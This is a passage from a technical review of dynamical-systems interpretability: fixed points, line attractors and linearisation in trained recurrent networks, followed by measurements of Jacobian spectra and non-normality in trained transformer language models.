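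| Transfer | Mean squared difference from the full network |
|---|---|
| New pulse to latest value | 0.0067 |
| Latest value to older value | 0.074 |

A random number between −1 and 1 has a variance of about 0.33, so the errors are about 2% and 22% of that. The linear pieces therefore reproduce the storage of the new value well and the transfer of the old value only roughly. The network is far more accurate, with a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁷ on its task.

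### Sentiment as a position on a line

These three tasks were deliberately simple. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* applied the method to networks that classified real reviews as favourable or unfavourable. It covered LSTMs, GRUs, update-gate networks and plain recurrent networks without gates. It trained each on three datasets: 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews, and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

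In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three dimensions captured about 90% of the variation in the state, far fewer than before training. Without input, the state almost stopped changing within a few steps. A search found about 500 approximate fixed points for each architecture, spread along a curve aligned with the output weights, so the state's position on the curve gives the network's current estimate of the review's sentiment.

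The slowest mode, which lasts about 1,000 tokens, is consistent with this account. Its right eigenvector points along the curve, and positive and negative words project onto its left eigenvector with opposite signs. Each such word moves the state slightly along the curve, and the state stays there while the other modes decay. The argument depends on the hundreds of points found along the curve, because an eigenvalue near 1 at a single point does not establish a line attractor. These points are only approximately fixed, but the threshold for q limits the typical change in a unit to about 0.0001 per token, or less than 0.02 over an average Yelp review.

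When the linear model used the nearest fixed point to predict the state one token ahead, its error was about 10% of the length of the state. A small error by this measure is weak evidence of accuracy, because a model that predicted no change would also have a small error wherever words move the state only slightly. Over many steps the errors accumulated, and the linearised LSTM classified reviews much less accurately than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the task is nearly linear and the linearised network fails because its Jacobians are approximate.

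Moving along a line in this way amounts to counting positive and negative words. A bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, also does this, so its accuracy shows how much counting can achieve. It scored 88.5% on IMDB, more than all four networks. On Yelp, it scored 93.4%, while the three gated architectures scored between 95.1% and 95.8%. Counting can therefore explain most of the networks' accuracy, but on Yelp the gated networks must also do something else. The results were similar for almost every architecture and dataset, though the plain network trained on Yelp had an unstable oscillation.

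The missing part seems to be mostly the effect of words that modify other words, such as the "not" in "not good". In the follow-up study described earlier, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo added these effects to a bag-of-words model. The expanded model recovered more than 90% of the networks' advantage. It contains only the effects they had identified, so this result is a useful check on the mechanism.

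### Selecting which input to integrate

A line attractor can also explain how a network accumulates one kind of evidence and ignores another. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) trained two monkeys to report either the main direction of motion or the main colour of a set of moving dots, depending on a cue. During the task, they recorded from 388 single neurons and 1,014 small groups of neurons in and around the frontal eye field, part of the prefrontal cortex.

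In the recordings, strong irrelevant motion affected the activity in this area more than moderate relevant motion did, yet it had almost no influence on the monkeys' choices. The motion results therefore did not support a common hypothesis that the brain filters out irrelevant information before it reaches this area. The results for colour were similar in one monkey and ambiguous in the other.

To find a mechanism that could work without filtering, Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a similar task. The network received motion and colour at full strength, plus an input giving the context. In each context, they found a line of fixed points with an attractor at each end, one for each choice. At each point along the line, one eigenvalue was near zero and all other modes decayed quickly.

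They then started the network at these fixed points and gave it one-millisecond pulses of motion or colour. A motion pulse initially moved the state about equally far along the line in both contexts. The state then moved further in the same direction in the motion context, but moved back in the colour context. The left eigenvector, which they call the selection vector, explains this difference. It changes with context because it overlaps strongly with the relevant input and is perpendicular to the irrelevant one. The right eigenvector points along the line.

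In an example with two coordinates, the line of fixed points is the first axis. The update rule takes (a, b) to (a + 0.5b, 0.5b) in the motion context and to (a − 0.5b, 0.5b) in the colour context, so the selection vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1) respectively. A motion pulse adds (1, 1) to the state, and a colour pulse adds (1, −1).

| Pulse | Context | After the pulse | One step later | Eventually |
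|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | Motion | (1, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) | (2, 0) |
| Motion | Colour | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| Colour | Motion | (1, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) |
| Colour | Colour | (1, −1) | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, 0) |

Every pulse first moves the state one unit along the line. The network later doubles the effect of the relevant pulse and erases the effect of the irrelevant one. This requires the left and right eigenvectors to differ, so the Jacobian must be non-normal.

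The linearised dynamics closely matched the full network's response to the pulses, so the selection vector is a strong candidate for how this network selects its inputs. The match is weaker evidence about the monkeys because the network reproduced only the main features of the recordings. Its motion and colour signals lasted as long as the inputs did, while those in the monkeys faded before the dots disappeared. Mante and colleagues say that their mechanism is sufficient but "need not be exclusive".

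In later work, Pagan and colleagues showed that context can change the selection vector, the effective input, or both, and Soldado-Magraner and colleagues found that recordings from monkeys did not clearly favour one explanation.

The distinction also depends on how one describes the state. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, published in 2025, linearises networks in terms of their units' firing rates. Let W be the recurrent weights, b the input weights, u the input, and G a diagonal matrix containing each unit's sensitivity at the slow point. Small deviations r in the firing rates then follow

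τ dr/dt = −r + GWr + Gbu.

Context changes G, so it changes both the effective input Gb and the selection vector. But one can also describe the same network by the total input x to each unit, where r = Gx. The equation is then

τ dx/dt = −x + WGx + bu.

The input direction b is now the same in every context, so only the selection vector changes. Both equations give the same lasting effect for each pulse. Anyone who claims that context changes "the input" or "the dynamics" therefore needs to specify the coordinates.

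The same selection mechanism can occur with other arrangements of fixed points. When Mante and colleagues trained a network only on strong signals and without internal noise, it developed a saddle between the two choices instead of a line attractor. This network did not have to accumulate evidence for long, but its left eigenvectors still selected the relevant input.

Noise also mattered when Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) trained networks to classify a noisy two-dimensional signal in many ways at once, in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*. The fixed points formed a two-dimensional sheet with two eigenvalues near zero, much like the slow points in the moving-average network. Networks trained without input noise did not form this sheet. Their explanation is that noise makes the correct answer less certain near a boundary between classes, so the network has to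 learn how far the signal is from each boundary, not just which side it is on.

### Motifs shared across tasks

A network that does many tasks could have separate fixed points for each task or reuse the same ones across tasks. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained networks on 15 tasks. In MemoryPro, the network sees a direction, remembers it, then responds in that direction, or in the opposite direction in MemoryAnti. The inputs are constant within each phase of a trial, so each phase has its own set of fixed points.

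In a network trained only on MemoryPro, the fixed points of the memory phase included a ring, with a position for each direction. During this phase, the ring lay in dimensions that had no effect on the network's output. When the signal to respond arrived, the ring rotated into dimensions that did affect the output, and the network gave its answer.

Driscoll and colleagues tested whether two phases use the same structure by changing the input from one phase's to the other's in steps of 5% and searching for fixed points at each step. They counted a structure as shared if it moved smoothly throughout, with no abrupt change in stability. By this test, MemoryPro and MemoryAnti share a ring, and two categorisation tasks share an unstable fixed point that pushes states away from the category boundary. But between DelayAnti, which requires a delayed response in the opposite direction, and ReactPro,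 which requires an immediate response in the same direction, the relevant fixed point jumped and its stability changed.

The test is better at finding shared structures than at ruling them out, because a jump along one path does not rule out a smooth change along another. The intermediate inputs also never occur in training, so a smooth path shows that two structures are related but not that the network uses them as one.

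Driscoll and colleagues also silenced groups of units that were most active in particular phases. Silencing the delayed-response group harmed only tasks with delayed responses. It stopped the ring from rotating towards the output but hardly changed the fixed points of the stimulus phase. The selective damage is unsurprising, since they chose the groups by their activity in those phases. The more useful finding is that the fixed points changed only in the phases where the network failed.

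The best evidence for reuse comes from networks learning a new task. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on other tasks, then taught them MemoryAnti by training only the input weights that signal this task. Networks already trained on DelayAnti and MemoryPro, which together contain the necessary parts, learned it about as quickly as networks trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks trained only on DelayPro and MemoryPro had never learned to respond in the opposite direction, and they learned MemoryAnti slowly and inconsistently.

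Much larger networks trained without noise also shared structures across tasks, so the sharing is not simply due to a shortage of units. None of the tasks led to self-sustaining oscillations like those of the sine-wave network, so it remains unclear whether networks reuse rhythms in the same way.

### Recent uses of the method

Researchers also use fixed points to check models fitted to neural activity. *JEDI* (2026) infers a recurrent network from recorded activity and compares its fixed points with those of the network that produced the data. On the MemoryPro task, the two networks' fixed points were arranged very similarly in all four phases. Comparing fixed points is a stricter test than predicting activity, because two models can produce similar trajectories with different fixed points. But it requires knowing the original system's true fixed points, which we don't know for a brain.

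*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) applies fixed-point search to networks that sort requests to a voice assistant into seven types, and finds attractors and saddles. The search sets the input to zero, whereas the network receives a new input with each word of a real request. The paper therefore treats finding the fixed points as a first step, to be followed by linearising around them and studying how changing inputs affect the dynamics.

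In *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network*, Abulikemu, Radmard and colleagues (2025) use the largest eigenvalue to measure stability. They trained a separate network for each participant in a brain-imaging study of schizophrenia, using the participant's scan to constrain the network's connections. Networks based on brains with a more differentiated hierarchy had lower values of q and smaller maximum eigenvalues while holding a memory. They interpret this as greater stability, which fits their hypothesis that schizophrenia makes neural states less stable. Reducing the eigenvalue of a growing mode does make the state more stable, but if a mode already decays and stores a continuous value, reducing its eigenvalue makes the network forget faster.

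*Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (Hannagan, 2026) applies the method to a Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network that classifies an image over 50 internal steps. The network has 4,096 neurons and computes its answer from a running record of which neurons are active together. This record changes at every step, so the network has no permanent fixed points. Hannagan therefore freezes the record and the neurons' recent input history at one step and searches for a fixed point of the resulting update rule.

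The search succeeded for 3,055 of 3,072 combinations of image and step. Every fixed point was an attractor, with a median largest eigenvalue magnitude of 0.15. Another 3,456 runs, started from random states or from states belonging to other images, all reached the same fixed point as the original run, which suggests that the network has a single attractor at each step. Untrained networks also had only attracting fixed points, so the architecture is enough to produce them. Training increased non-normality, raising the median ratio of the largest singular value to the largest eigenvalue magnitude from about 7 to about 23.

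When the record is not frozen, the fixed point moves at every step and the state follows one step behind. On average, the state was 5.9 from the previous fixed point and 41.4 from the current one. Hannagan points out that much of this follows from the strong attraction, since a single step covers most of the distance to the fixed point. It is therefore unsurprising that the moving fixed point shows the same travelling wave of activity across neurons as the network.

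A more specific explanation is that the wave might have been activity passing along a hidden chain, since the Jacobian's Schur form was almost entirely feedforward. In that case, neurons further along the chain should reach their peak later. Hannagan found essentially no relationship between position in the chain and time of peak activity (median rank correlation −0.08). One reason is that the Jacobian, and with it the chain, changes at every step. The test is not conclusive, because the Schur form is not unique and a neuron's position in the chain depends on which one is used. But there is no positive evidence for the chain explanation, and Hannagan leaves open what the non-normality does for the network.

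## Testing the linear account of recurrent networks against the full dynamics

Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers who linearise a network, find a plausible mechanism in its eigenvectors and check some of the predictions. A harder test is to run the linear approximations in place of the network and see whether they reproduce its behaviour. Smith and colleagues tried this on the three-bit memory task and a version of the motion-and-colour task. The standard method failed because its approximations diverged from the network's activity over many steps.

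### Running the linear pieces forward

For the standard method, Smith and colleagues linearised around the fixed point nearest to the current state, but the nearest one doesn't always give the best prediction. The unit h′ = tanh(1.5h) has fixed points at 0 and about 0.859, and a state of 0.45 is closer to the outer one. Linearising there predicts a next state of 0.698, while linearising at 0 predicts 0.675. The true next state is 0.588, so linearising at the more distant point is more accurate here, although neither prediction is good.

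Errors then build up, especially in the directions that hold memories. Suppose that every linear step adds the same small error e along a mode with an eigenvalue λ between 0 and 1. The total error approaches

e/(1 − λ).

For λ = 0.5 the limit is 2e, and for λ = 0.99 it is 100e. For λ = 1 there is no limit, because a linear rule that preserves a stored value also preserves every error in it.

Smith and colleagues' solution was to train the network and its linear approximation together. Their Jacobian switching linear dynamical system has its own state a, and a small auxiliary network E chooses the point e around which to linearise:

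eₜ = E(aₜ₋₁)

aₜ = eₜ + J(eₜ)(aₜ₋₁ − eₜ) + Jᵢₙ(eₜ)(xₜ − x*).

J and Jᵢₙ are the Jacobians of the nonlinear network, so the only additional weights are those of E. The training loss has four terms. Two measure the task errors of the nonlinear network and the linear system, and a third measures the distance between their states. The fourth measures how far the nonlinear network would move e in one step, so minimising it pushes e towards a fixed or slow point.

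The co-trained system was compared with the standard method on relative error, which is the distance between the linear and true states divided by the length of the true state. This error was averaged over held-out trials and ten training runs. The test was easier for the standard method, which received the network's true previous state at every step and had to predict only one step ahead. The co-trained system ran through all 25 steps of a trial from its own earlier states. Its error was still much smaller on the three-bit task and substantially smaller on the integration task.

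This shows that some networks can do these tasks by switching between linear rules. It is weaker evidence about ordinary trained networks, because co-training can change the mechanism. An ordinary GRU solved the three-bit task with a stable fixed point for each memory and saddles between them. Smith and colleagues report in their supplement that the memories in the co-trained GRU were only marginally stable, and that additional marginally stable points replaced the saddles. The same change occurred when co-training started from the weights of a GRU that had already learned the task.

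The co-trained GRU selects its inputs with left eigenvectors. In each memory state, three of the six possible pulses should flip a bit. Smith and colleagues multiplied the nine leading left eigenvectors by the effect of each pulse on the state, and the products were essentially zero except for those three pulses.

Co-training made little difference to the mechanism on the integration task. Ordinary training also produced a line of fixed points with an eigenvalue of 1 and left eigenvectors nearly perpendicular to the irrelevant input. The better linear fit is therefore more relevant to ordinary networks on this task than on the three-bit task.

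Smith and colleagues also applied co-training to a model of activity in a monkey's motor system, fitted to 202 neurons over 2,296 reaching trials. The linear system had the same eigenvalues and eigenvectors at every step of every trial, so a single linear rule was enough. A model trained without co-training also had one fixed point. These results strongly support a linear description of the model, but they do not test switching between fixed points, because the model had only one.

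One suggested use of co-training is to look for the method's limits. If training doesn't produce an accurate linear system, the task may need dynamics that switching between fixed points cannot describe. A failure could also mean that the optimisation went wrong, so a success is easier to interpret.

### Fixed points that a search misses

Switching between fixed points also depends on having found the right ones, and studies differ in what they count as fixed. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* accepts a point only if the state there moves no faster than about a millionth per unit of time. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* accepts speeds up to about 0.014, a limit some 14,000 times higher. *The effects of the post-delay epochs on working memory error reduction*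 also counts slow points where the search got stuck as fixed points. A loose threshold may be fine for a short task, but it makes the number of fixed points hard to compare across papers.

The results of a fixed-point search also depend on the number and spread of its starting states. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* starts six searches for each rhythm, one from the average activity and five from slight perturbations of it. This is a sensible way to look for a fixed point in the middle of an oscillation, but it could easily miss one elsewhere.

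Katz and Reggia (2016), in *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, measured how much a search can miss. Their alternative method follows a curve through the space of states. Let f(h) be the change that the network makes to a state h in one step, and choose any direction c. A directional fibre is the set of states where

f(h) = αc

for some number α. In a network with n units, pointing along c imposes n − 1 conditions on n coordinates, which normally leaves a curve. Every fixed point lies on the fibre, with α = 0. The program therefore moves along the curve in small steps and records each place where α passes through zero.

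In one network with 64 tanh units, the fibre method found 694 fixed points that a standard search missed, and the standard search found 476 that the fibre method missed. Rounding errors cannot explain the difference, because the standard search would gain only 86 points even if Katz and Reggia's test had wrongly rejected every doubtful one. The fibre method can miss points when a fibre consists of several separate curves, because following one does not lead to the others. A network may visit only a few of its fixed points during a task, so a search that misses hundreds may still find the important ones, but it cannot show that the network has no others.

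The problem is harder still for large chaotic networks. *Fixed point geometry in chaotic neural networks* (Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that even the location of fixed points is unknown in high-dimensional systems.

In a piecewise-linear network, the update rule is linear within each region, so one can solve for its fixed point exactly and then check whether the solution lies in that region. If it doesn't, the solution is "virtual" and the network has no fixed point in that region. *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) turns this check into a search algorithm called SCYFI. It starts in a random region and solves for the fixed point. If the solution is virtual, it moves to the region where the solution lies and tries again.

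For example, the unit h′ = max(0, 0.5h − 1) is active when h is above 2. Solving h = 0.5h − 1 gives h = −2, which is outside the active region. The algorithm moves to the inactive region, where the rule is h′ = 0, and finds the true fixed point at 0.

SCYFI also finds cycles, in which the network repeats a fixed sequence of states. Eisenmann and colleagues trained a network with six state variables and about a million linear regions on recordings of a rodent cortical neuron's voltage. SCYFI found a stable cycle of 39 states that corresponded to the neuron's spiking. A search for fixed points alone would have missed this cycle.

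With enough random restarts, SCYFI will find every fixed point and every cycle up to a chosen length, but users can't tell when it has found them all. Eisenmann and colleagues observed that it was usually fast, but proved this only under certain conditions on the weights.

*Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for finding every fixed point of a low-rank piecewise-linear network. In a network of rank 2, the recurrent weights confine the activity to a plane, and each unit's switching boundary crosses that plane in a line. With 100 ReLU units, these lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, compared with about 10³⁰ in the full space. A computer can solve for the fixed point in each region of the plane. The method becomes impractical as the rank increases, because the maximum number of regions reaches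 about 19 trillion at rank 10.

SCYFI computes fixed points exactly but can miss some of them. Pals and colleagues tested it on a rank-2 network with 17 fixed points. Given the same number of matrix inversions as the complete method, SCYFI generally did not find all 17. It did better when they restricted its search to the regions that the network can reach.

### One task, many spectra

Jarne found that simple logical tasks do not each have a characteristic set of eigenvalues, or spectrum, that would let a researcher identify a network's computation. Jarne trained more than 20 tanh networks for each task with each of two types of random starting weights, then computed the eigenvalues of the recurrent weights. These are also the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at the silent state, where all units are at zero.

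For the AND and XOR tasks, over 70% of networks had at least three eigenvalues with magnitude above 1, usually one real eigenvalue and a complex pair. In about 10%, all the eigenvalues with magnitude above 1 were real. For OR, the number depended on the starting weights. Networks that started from random orthogonal matrices, whose eigenvalues all have magnitude 1, mostly ended with three eigenvalues above that magnitude, while those that started from independent Gaussian weights mostly ended with one.

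Networks with the same output also differed in their internal activity. When an AND network receives only one of its two pulses, its output has to stay at zero. The units' activity decayed to zero in some networks. In others it settled at constant nonzero values or oscillated indefinitely, and the output weights cancelled it out.

Linearising at the silent state often gives the correct frequency for this activity, but not the correct size. For example, a complex pair of eigenvalues 1.2 ± 0.3i has magnitude 1.24, so the linear rule predicts growth of 24% per step indefinitely. The pair also rotates the state by 14° per step, which gives a cycle of about 26 steps. If saturation weakens all units about equally, it cancels the growth but leaves the angle unchanged. Consistent with this, Jarne found that the oscillation frequency was close to that given by the ratio of the eigenvalue's imaginary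 and real parts.

Eigenvalues at the silent state reveal little about the stability of the states that hold a network's answers. The unit h′ = tanh(1.5h) has a slope of 1.5 at zero, which is unstable, and 0.394 at its two memories, which are stable. Two networks with different spectra at zero might therefore have similar Jacobians at the states that hold their answers, and comparing those Jacobians would be a better test of whether the networks share a mechanism. But even these Jacobians can differ between networks that do the same task. In Smith and colleagues' three-bit experiment, the GRU with ordinary training had stable memories, while the co-trained GRU had only marginally stable ones.

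A network's spectrum therefore limits which tasks it can do but doesn't identify the one it does. Jarne found that an OR network needs at least one eigenvalue with a real part above 1, because its activity has to persist after the pulse. But some OR networks also had growing modes that none of the task's inputs excited. Two networks with the same recurrent weights also have the same spectrum, yet they can do different tasks if their input or output weights differ.

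### Line attractors under small changes to the weights

A perfect line attractor needs an eigenvalue of exactly 0 in continuous time at every point along the line, and almost any change to the weights destroys it. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, illustrate this with two units that inhibit each other:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − wx₂)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − wx₁).

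When w = 1, every point on the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is fixed. While both units are active, the eigenvalues are w − 1 along the line and −1 − w across it. The network can store a number as s = (x₁ − x₂)/2, which ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. The table shows what happens to a stored value of 0.1 when w changes by 1%.

| w | Eigenvalue along the line | s after 10 time units | s after 1,000 time units |
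|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.090 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.111 | 0.500 |

At w = 0.99, the network has a single attractor in the middle and eventually loses all the information it stored. At w = 1.01, there is an attractor at each end with a saddle between them, so the network eventually retains only the sign of s. Critics have good reason to doubt that an exact line attractor could exist in a brain, where synapses change constantly, or in a trained network, whose weights are adjusted in noisy steps.

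Ságodi and colleagues accept this but argue that the network still performs the computation. After 10 time units, ten times as long as a single unit's activity would last, the stored value has changed by only about 0.01. The line has become a slow manifold, a curve along which the state drifts slowly. If the state is pushed off the curve, it returns quickly. A theorem by Neil Fenichel guarantees such a manifold after any sufficiently small change, provided that the original attractor is bounded and attracts states from the sides at a rate well separated from zero. The new manifold is close to the original and has the same topology, so a ring remains a closed loop.

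The theorem leads to a limit on forgetting. If the state never drifts along the manifold faster than a speed v, the average error after time t is at most

vt.

For w = 1.01, the fastest drift in s is about 0.005 per time unit, so the error after 10 units is at most about 0.05. Ságodi and colleagues also prove a converse, that a suitable slow manifold whose drift is at most v can be made into a perfect continuous attractor by altering the rates of change by no more than v.

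They then trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs to remember an angle or to keep track of one while turning. The most common solution was a ring of alternating attractors and saddles, though a few networks used slow oscillations instead. Along the ring, the largest eigenvalue fluctuated around zero and was clearly separated from the next largest. The number of fixed points varied widely between networks, but the memory error stayed within the theoretical limit over the 256 steps used in training.

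Networks that had performed equally well could differ greatly after much longer times. With eight evenly spaced attractors on a ring, any angle ends up within 22.5° of its original value, and the average error is about 11°. With an oscillation, the error can reach 180°. Predicting how a network will handle a longer delay requires knowing the drift around the whole ring, not just the eigenvalues at one point.

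The evidence from trained networks has limits too. Ságodi and colleagues added noise to the state during training, which favours manifolds that attract nearby states, and used linear outputs, which exclude some memories based on oscillations. They note that their theory does not rule out good solutions far from any continuous attractor.

The requirement that the attractor be bounded also matters. The rule h′ = λh + 0.01 has an attractor at 10 when λ = 0.999. As λ rises to 1, the attractor moves to infinity, and at λ = 1.001 there is only a repeller at −10. Starting from 0, the two rules reach 0.95 and 1.05 after 100 steps, but about 10 and 219,000 after 10,000 steps.

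Eisenmann and colleagues proved that the gradient of the training loss becomes infinite at this kind of transition in piecewise-linear networks. One such transition occurred while they were training the network on the cortical neuron. The network had been reproducing the voltage fairly well, but after the transition its state diverged to minus infinity. A small change in weights that does little harm to a network holding a memory briefly can therefore ruin one that has to run indefinitely.

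### Networks that never come to rest

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* reports that the sentiment networks are very often close to a fixed point, even while processing text, which makes them a favourable case for linearisation. In other tasks, the input keeps moving the state, so researchers have to decide which input to hold constant.

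*Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* studies networks that receive odours and rewards. Both always change the beliefs that the task requires, so a fixed point of those beliefs can exist only when neither is present. The study started the network from 20 states that had followed an odour or a reward and ran it without further input until it settled. This method shows where the network goes between events, but it finds only attractors and doesn't describe the response to the events.

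Some tasks have no natural resting input. In *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020), an agent moves at every step and the network always receives its latest action. To let the state settle, the study replaced this input with the average of all four possible actions. The agent's position was easy to decode from the state at first, but accuracy began to fall after about 25 steps, which the study takes as a sign that the network was heading towards irrelevant fixed points. The useful states were slow points, so the method had to stop the run before the network drifted away from them.

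Averaging the input can also give a misleading Jacobian. Suppose that a unit follows h′ = tanh(1.5h + x) and that x is always either 2 or −2. With the average input of 0, small deviations from h = 0 grow, and the unit has two stable states that can store a memory. With either actual input, the slope at h = 0 is only 0.106 and the unit loses about 89% of a small deviation in one step, so it doesn't have the memory that the averaged analysis predicts.

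Eisenmann and colleagues point out that a network with inputs can always be rewritten as a larger system without them, by treating the inputs as parameters or as additional state variables. The mathematics of autonomous systems then applies, but the rewriting doesn't create fixed points. For example, if the input is a sine wave, the larger system includes that oscillation and never comes to rest. Lyapunov exponents don't require fixed points, because they are computed from the Jacobians along the actual trajectory, but they measure only average growth rates and don't reveal a mechanism.

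A network's state can keep changing even without input. Ichikawa and Kaneko's network stores a signal's frequency in the size of a slowly changing oscillation. The relationship between frequency and size developed only during the delay after the signal ended, while the network discarded the signal's phase. Networks trained to compare slopes or noise levels used the same kind of code. The memory is lost once the oscillation settles, so analysing only the network's long-run behaviour would not have shown how it stores the frequency.

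### Recovering a known mechanism

In most of these studies, nobody knows the correct mechanism independently of the analysis. Pals and colleagues avoided this problem by training one network, the teacher, and then fitting a second network, the student, to noisy recordings of the teacher's activity. The teacher had rank 2, so they could plot its complete dynamics on a plane and compare them with the student's.

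When the teacher produced an oscillation, the student recovered its dynamics, its frequency and the amount of noise in its state. The student also recovered the oscillation from simulated spike counts. In another test, the teacher was trained to store one of eight angles and developed an approximate ring attractor. The student developed one too when given the same inputs, and Pals and colleagues used their complete method to find all of the student's fixed points. These results are encouraging, but the tests were easy because the student had the same general form as the teacher and the dynamics were only two-dimensional.

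A noisy model with three dimensions fit one minute of human brain activity, recorded from 64 electrodes, as well as an earlier deterministic model with 16. Pals and colleagues suspect that simple dynamics plus noise can explain what the earlier model represented as complicated chaos. The two models have different numbers of modes, so a good fit to the recordings does not determine which eigenvalues describe the brain's dynamics.

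## Jacobian spectra measured in trained transformers

Researchers studying recurrent networks usually had a candidate mechanism, such as a line attractor, and used Jacobians to test it. Most of what large language models do has no candidate mechanism yet, so several groups have computed the Jacobians of trained transformers and described their spectra. They want to learn how many directions a layer amplifies, whether different layers amplify the same ones, and how much of a small change reaches the last layer.

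### Computing a layer's Jacobian

Deep-learning software can multiply a layer's Jacobian by a vector without storing the matrix. A forward-mode derivative takes a change v in the input and returns Jv, the resulting change in the output. A reverse-mode derivative takes a vector u at the output and returns uᵀJ. If u has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, uᵀJ is row i of the Jacobian, so 4,096 reverse-mode calculations give the complete matrix for one token in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. This matrix takes up about 67 megabytes at 32-bit precision. Storing one for each of 32 layers and 1,000 texts would take more than 2 terabytes. Fernando and Guitchounts summarised each matrix by its singular values, and computed eigenvalues only from each layer's mean matrix.

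A Jacobian that covers every token of a text is far larger. For 1,000 tokens with 1,536 coordinates each, it has about 2.4 trillion entries. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) studied a model of this width, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 that writes out its reasoning before it answers. To find the largest singular value of its attention Jacobians, they started with a random vector, multiplied it by J and then by Jᵀ, rescaled the result and repeated this 50 times. Each round multiplies the component along an input singular direction by σ². If the largest singular value is 10% above the next, the component along its direction grows about 14,000 times more than the other over the 50 rounds. The method takes little compute but gives only the largest singular value.

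The result also depends on which tokens the derivative connects. *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2024) computed a separate matrix for each pair of tokens, giving the effect of one token's state on what the layer adds to the other. A change to the last token cannot affect earlier tokens, because each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. Only the matrix connecting the last token to itself is therefore needed at each layer. Adding the identity to each of these matrices and multiplying them across layers gives the change's exact first-order effect on the token's final state.

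Fernando and Guitchounts, as described earlier, instead passed the last token's state through each layer alone. To see what this leaves out, it helps to split the effect of a small change on attention's output into two parts, as Jaca and colleagues do:

δY = (δA)XW + A(δX)W.

X contains the tokens' states, A the attention weights, and W the learned matrix that transforms what attention copies. The first term, routing, is the effect of a change in the states through the attention weights. The second, mixing, is its effect through the copied content, with the weights held fixed. When a sequence has only one token, its attention weight is always 1, so the Jacobian includes mixing at full strength and no routing.

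Suppose that each state is a single number, that attention copies states unchanged, and that the score between two tokens is the product of their states. If an earlier token has state 3 and the last token has state 1, the last token's attention weight on itself is 0.12. A small increase in the last token's state raises its attention output by 0.33 per unit, of which 0.12 comes from mixing, with the weights held fixed, and 0.21 from routing, through the change in the weights. If the last token were alone, the increase would be 1 per unit.

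The MLP is affected too, because its input contains attention's output. When Fernando and Guitchounts multiply the layers' Jacobians together, the product only approximates how the model propagates a change, even though each matrix in it is an exact derivative. They take each layer's input from a real run of the model, but an isolated layer would not produce the input used for the next Jacobian.

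Averaging Jacobians over texts also affects the result, because the mean matrix may resemble none of the matrices averaged. For example, a quarter-turn to the left and a quarter-turn to the right average to the zero matrix.

### How non-normality changes with depth

Fernando and Guitchounts studied Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using 1,000 text samples from Wikipedia. OLMo's developers publish intermediate versions of the model, so Fernando and Guitchounts could also analyse it before training, after 471,000 steps, and after 1.41 million steps, when pretraining ended. The untrained version has the same architecture but random weights, so it is a good control for effects of the architecture.

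One of the main measures is self-alignment, the overlap between the 64 input directions that a layer stretches most and the 64 corresponding output directions. It is 1 if the two sets span the same space and about 0.016 for random directions in 4,096 dimensions (0.025 in Gemma's 2,560).

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
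| OLMo, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

In every trained model, self-alignment rises with depth. Llama's relative Henrici departure, which measures non-normality, falls from 0.91 to 0.47. In Llama, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value starts at about a million, drops to between 100 and 1,000 in the middle layers and rises again to between 100,000 and a million.

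The rising symmetry could simply mean that the skip connection's identity matrix matters more in later layers. Fernando and Guitchounts reject this explanation because R, the Jacobian without the identity, has a self-alignment below about 0.20 at every layer. But if R stays non-normal at every depth, the full Jacobian J can become nearly symmetric only if R shrinks relative to the identity, so this result fits the explanation well. They also found that the size of R relative to J falls from 0.963 to 0.518.

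The same figures give a rough estimate of R's non-normality. Adding the identity to a matrix shifts its eigenvalues but leaves the off-diagonal part of its Schur form unchanged, so dividing J's relative departure by the size ratio gives R's. Assuming that both pairs of figures come from the same layers, R's relative departure is about 0.94 at the start of the network and 0.91 at the end. By this estimate, what a layer adds is almost as non-normal late in the network as early on, and most of the trend in J's non-normality comes from the size of the addition.

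Normalisation may explain why R shrinks. Llama rescales the state to a standard size before each attention part and each MLP. Jaca and colleagues give the derivative of this operation as

(1/S)P,

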